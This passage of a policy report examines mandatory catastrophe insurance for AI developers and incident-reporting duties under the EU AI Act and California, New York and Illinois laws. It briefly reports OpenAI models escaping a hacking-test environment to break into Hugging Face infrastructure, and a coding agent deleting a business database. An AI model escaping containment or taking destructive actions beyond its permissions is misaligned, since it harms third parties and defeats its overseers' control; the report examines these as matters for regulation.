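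Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to improve safety for catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction. It has much less potential where risks are small or where accidents involve a company's own product, because the market already gives companies some reason to be careful.

Developers may buy too little insurance voluntarily, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. Insurance that paid out up to $50 billion would cost at least $50 million a year, so the developer would not buy that much voluntarily. If a law required the coverage, the premium would give the developer a much stronger reason to reduce the risk.

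Trout also expects developers to underinvest in safety research because they are racing for market share, rivals benefit from their discoveries, and the young industry is overconfident. An insurer covering several developers could pay for research that helps them all.

Such an insurer is unlikely to appear without government action. Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, preferably through a single specialized insurer they own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' catastrophes, so it would have a reason to demand that they be careful. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay within the company.

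Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The proposal also depends on estimating the chance of disasters that have never happened. An insurer that got those estimates badly wrong might collect premiums for years without making developers any safer.

### What the EU requires companies to report

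Reporting rules can expose failures without putting a price on them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

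Under the Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the Act contains no duty to report lesser incidents.

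Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their designs change significantly.

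Most business agents will stay outside the rule even then. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) lists the sensitive areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Writing sales quotes and maintaining a retail website are not among them. Amazon's six-hour outage in March 2026 would therefore almost certainly not have been reportable under Article 73, despite a reported 6.3 million lost orders. Nor would the deletion of PocketOS's database, since a coding agent used for ordinary business software isn't a high-risk system.

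Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the EU did not delay. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The duty applies whether a customer uses the model for hiring or for sales quotes, but it covers only serious harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic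 how many incidents they had and how they changed their safety practices in response.

Under the 2026 changes, the AI Office will receive serious-incident reports directly when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the same model caused similar harm at several firms, the office could recognize a shared flaw that the individual firms can't see.

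### What US rules require

US firms have no general duty under federal law to report agent failures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws apply to developers, so a dental equipment company whose agent deletes its records would not have to report the deletion.

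Even the developers' reporting duty is narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. As passed in 2025, SB 53 made a loss of control over a model reportable if it caused death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

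High reporting thresholds keep regulators from receiving more reports than they can handle. If firms had to report every correction, 1,000 programmers making ten a day would generate 2.2 million reports a year, almost all of them about trivial mistakes. But with a high threshold, regulators can't calculate how often agents fail, or notice a frequent small failure that might one day cause serious harm.

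### Which failures would come into view?

| Failure | Price per result | Insurance | Incident-reporting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-minute correction | Hidden if the task ends in success | Below the deductible | Not reportable |
| Four changed addresses at Harbor Dental | Probably billed as a success | Probably below the deductible | Not reportable |
| A deleted business database | At most, a refund of the fee | A possible claim under a cyber policy | Usually not reportable |
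| A six-hour retail outage | At most, a refund of the fee | A possible claim for lost business | Usually not reportable |
| A developer's model breaking into another company | Not a customer's task | Depends on the policy | Reportable in the EU in OpenAI's case, but not under California's law |

The firm still needs its own records for the first two rows. An insurer could encourage this by offering a discount to firms that log agents' mistakes and the time spent on repairs. For a firm with 200 employees, a discount of more than about $8,000 a year would pay for recording repairs for one week each quarter.
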